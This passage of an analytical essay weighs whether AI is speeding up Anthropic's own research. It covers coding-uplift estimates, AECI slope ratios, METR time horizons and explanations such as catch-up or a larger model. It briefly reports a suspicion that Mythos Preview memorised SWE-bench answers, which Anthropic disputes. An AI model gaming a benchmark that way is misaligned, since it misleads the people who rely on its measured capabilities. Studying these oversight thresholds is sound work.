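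This result barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers cut coding to 17% of their time, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75. If it substitutes well (an elasticity of 2), they spend 83% of their time coding and must code 4.8 times as fast for the same output, and the uplift is 2.91.

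A more serious problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. Kwa considered several reasons for this:

- AI may speed up routine code much more than important code. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote more code when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as much. Applying that as well reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.
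- Researchers may be writing code that is barely useful, such as an elaborate chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another, because it is now so cheap.
- They may also be spending too much time on code because working with AI is fun.

Kwa's central estimate was still about 2.5. He doubted that wordiness could explain more than a factor of about 2. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. But output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He also thought his assumption about other work was pessimistic. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

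Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a doubling for individual researchers was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on one metric. He suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and Kwa's argument no longer holds. Under Kwa's simple formula, 2.5 times as much code gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. Much of the gap between Greenblatt and Kwa could therefore depend on how much of the new code is worth having, which Anthropic can study but outsiders cannot.

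Kwa says Anthropic ran its survey in March, when the figure for merged code was closer to 5.8 than to 8. The simple formula gives 2.4 for that quarter, before any correction for wordy or low-value code. His method therefore supports a large gain from AI at the time of the survey, but not a fourfold gain from coding alone.

Kwa wrote that the pace would double at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt put the figure at 5.3. Both figures come from the same formula, but Kwa stopped after its first step, which gives the uplift needed to double the speed of *research* (3.52^0.55 = 2). Greenblatt's 5.3 is the uplift needed to double the speed of *overall AI progress*, including the third of it that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate AI capabilities, so 5.3 is the right figure to compare with it. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the current uplift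 gives an overall progress multiplier of about 1.44, which supports Anthropic's claim to be below 2. Anthropic would need roughly twice that uplift to double the pace of overall progress.

Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying the acceleration is "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and falls "well short of" a sustained doubling. He attributes the passage to the Mythos Preview system card, but it does not appear in the card's section on automated research. He thinks Anthropic's lower estimate probably measures something different from his, because it covers compute as well as labor.

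He did not find this reassuring, because computing power is roughly tripling each year and that growth doesn't count towards the threshold. He calculated that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would be going about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution had doubled its speed. Compute and AI's contribution grow together in practice, so a threshold that counts only AI's share will be met later than the total speed of research might suggest.

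## Was the jump in capability a sign of AI speeding up AI research?

Besides the productivity figure, Anthropic reported that its models' capabilities had recently been rising faster than before. Most of the dispute is about the cause.

### How Anthropic measured the speed-up

No single benchmark can track years of progress, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. In its standard form:

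expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit all the known results, so no model has to be tested on every benchmark.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

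To get the slope ratio, Anthropic takes each model's best AECI score, drops any model that didn't advance the company's frontier, and plots the rest over time. It picks a breakpoint, fits a straight line on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists the slopes behind these two extremes. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

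The higher ratio is fragile because almost everything depends on where a single model, Mythos Preview, falls. The post's author estimated from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days earlier. That is a pace of about 48 points a year, or three times the earlier slope. If the gap between the models had been one month longer, the ratio would have been about two. (The author did not make these two calculations.)

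Anthropic also acknowledged that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which leaves wide error bars on the model's score. Its greatest worry was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and said the size of the bend varied significantly across its checks. The error bars come from refitting the index on random 80% samples of the same benchmarks, so they don't measure how a very different set would change the score.

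Anthropic checks the slope for acceleration. If it finds none, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing any, but if it finds some, it has to investigate further. Mowshowitz replied, "Dare I say that acceleration has been detected." He was right, and the range of ratios extends well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The company's conclusion therefore depends on showing that AI didn't cause the acceleration.

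### Anthropic's reasons for crediting people

Anthropic gave four reasons, the most direct of which came from interviews. It interviewed the people involved in the gains it could identify and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but didn't report whether they agreed.

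Outsiders therefore have to take the central claim on trust. METR's trial suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so researchers' reports that it helped little are more credible. But researchers also have a reason to credit themselves rather than AI, and interviews about a few big advances could miss AI help spread over hundreds of small tasks.

Anthropic also argued that if AI had caused the bend, the effect would have come from earlier models rather than Mythos Preview, since those were the ones available while it was building Mythos Preview. Greenblatt wrote in a footnote to his post that this "seems backward", because if weaker models had caused a large speed-up, a stronger one should cause a larger one.

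He called this a minor or moderate issue, but his objection makes Anthropic's argument much less useful. If the interviews are accurate, AI didn't cause the bend and the company doesn't need the argument, but if they are wrong, the argument is a reason to worry more about Mythos Preview. Anthropic is still right that the slope can't show Mythos Preview's own contribution, which Mowshowitz expected to become visible only after another few months.

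Anthropic's third reason was that productivity gains don't convert one for one into progress. It applied this to the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, which came too late to explain the bend, but the same reasoning applied to earlier models is the best public argument for Anthropic's conclusion. Even if the Opus 4.6 survey's median of 2 and mean of 2.52 were true serial labor accelerations, under Greenblatt's model they would give overall progress multipliers of only about 1.3 and 1.4. With his higher labor exponent, the mean would give 1.6. All three are below the lowest slope ratio of 1.86, so AI's help to researchers probably can't explain the whole bend.

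The writer Benjamin Todd made a similar argument with lower numbers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He assumed that labor productivity had risen by a factor of about 1.6, in line with Greenblatt's guess, and estimated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

Finally, Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became less clear once Anthropic looked at the full timeline.

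Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias because it focused on positive claims. Checking only impressive-sounding claims will mostly find exaggerations, and nobody reported searching for contributions that staff had underrated. Reliable execution can also speed up research a great deal, even when a person had the idea. Because these claims concern work done with Mythos Preview, they provide little evidence about what caused the earlier bend.

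### The 87-hour prediction

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* has the most alarming calculation, although its author thought the jump was probably an outlier. It converts the AECI jump into a 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

The author assumed that the time horizon doubles every three months. Dividing that by the highest slope ratio, 4.28, gives a doubling every 0.7 months, or about 2.86 doublings in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The predicted horizon is 12 hours × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks.

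The author then considered what would happen if the horizon doubled every month from there. Seven more doublings would take it past 11,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The author didn't think this was likely, but didn't rule it out.

The 87-hour figure depends on using the highest ratio. The same method gives 48 hours with a ratio of 3 and about 28 with the lowest ratio. Todd expected around 40 hours, based on how closely METR's earlier results had followed the AECI.

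In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour prediction is well outside that interval. But METR estimates that only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and it warned that measurements in this range are unstable. According to Todd, the longest task takes 30 hours. The tests therefore couldn't have confirmed an 87-hour horizon.

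The 80% time horizon is a better check because METR has more tasks of that length. Todd predicted about 6 hours and had said in advance that this result was one to watch. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1 hour and 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calls this roughly 1.6 doublings, but it is 1.4. The paper roughly estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every three to four months, which would mean Mythos Preview made four to six months of progress in about two. That is much slower than the alarming calculation implied, but still faster than the earlier trend.

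The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the panic over METR's graph was misplaced. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated summary of his argument, he considered a 50% success rate too low a bar to show reliable performance. He also argued that short software tasks don't represent general intelligence, and that some of the improvement may have come from adding symbolic tools instead of scaling up models.

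The gap between 16 hours and 3 hours supports his point about reliability. But the 80% horizon rose quickly too, so progress may still have sped up. Software is a large part of AI research, so a model that is good at software could speed up that research without being generally intelligent, whether its skill comes from scale or from tools.

### A larger model and a company catching up

*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 post in the newsletter Point Estimate, compares the model with those of other companies. Mythos Preview is five to seven months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's chart. The post's author recalculated its score using Epoch's code and the available public benchmark results, and found it only about one month ahead of the industry, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate was two months ahead with a different selection of benchmarks, and 1.6 months ahead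 when the AECI score was converted directly.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows why the selection of benchmarks matters. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it, ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of the problems to be seriously flawed, which suggests that a model can't fairly score much above 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the flawed problems. The post's author suspected that it had memorised answers, though Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main explanation for the model's gains. The author therefore used SWE-bench Pro instead for the two-month estimate, but Mythos Preview may have memorised some of those answers too.

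The dates are also hard to compare because the post uses the general release date for every other model but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had no general release. That could make it look further ahead than it was.

The writer Ramez Naam had also converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. He concluded that Claude models had moved from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, without the industry as a whole speeding up. Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but argued that Claude models should be compared with each other. Earlier Claude models did poorly on the index because of particular weaknesses, which he expected Mythos Preview to share. If it no longer underperforms, he would count that as a break in the trend.

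Comparing Claude models with each other makes sense for judging whether Anthropic's own research sped up. But the comparison with the industry suggests a cause other than AI, because a company that is behind may improve quickly for a while as it catches up. Todd considered "catch-up or a fluke" one of the two most plausible explanations.

His other leading explanation was an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggested to him that it might be about five times as large. Such an increase brings future progress forward, but Anthropic couldn't keep repeating it at the same rate. One reader similarly argued that a company that has been training smaller models gets a one-time gain on the index when it adds a larger one.

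Claude Opus 4.7 was an early test of this explanation. In its system card, Anthropic reported that the model was only 1.0 AECI points above the trend through Opus 4.6, within the normal error, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's research had sped up generally, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, so the result fits a one-time gain from size much better. It is weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview could do for later models, because Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 just nine days after it. The same reader also wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case Opus 4.7 might have needed that help to stay on the trend.

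### Later models

Todd said that the next one or two big releases would help show whether the faster trend was real. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's AI research capabilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement". In September, it said the 5.1 models' ability to speed up its research was "in line with current trends". These statements suggest that there was no second jump like the one to Mythos Preview. They don't show that progress returned to its old pace, because a model can be on trend even if the trend has become steeper.

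Anthropic did see signs of faster work inside the company. Its *When AI builds itself*, also from June, says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain but "indicates an acceleration". Faster output from engineers does not necessarily mean faster progress in capabilities. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

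The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a share of the work can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. But the February figure supports the company's account of the jump. Staff first used Mythos Preview that month, so Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research when the company built it, though this was no longer true for the models Anthropic was building in August.
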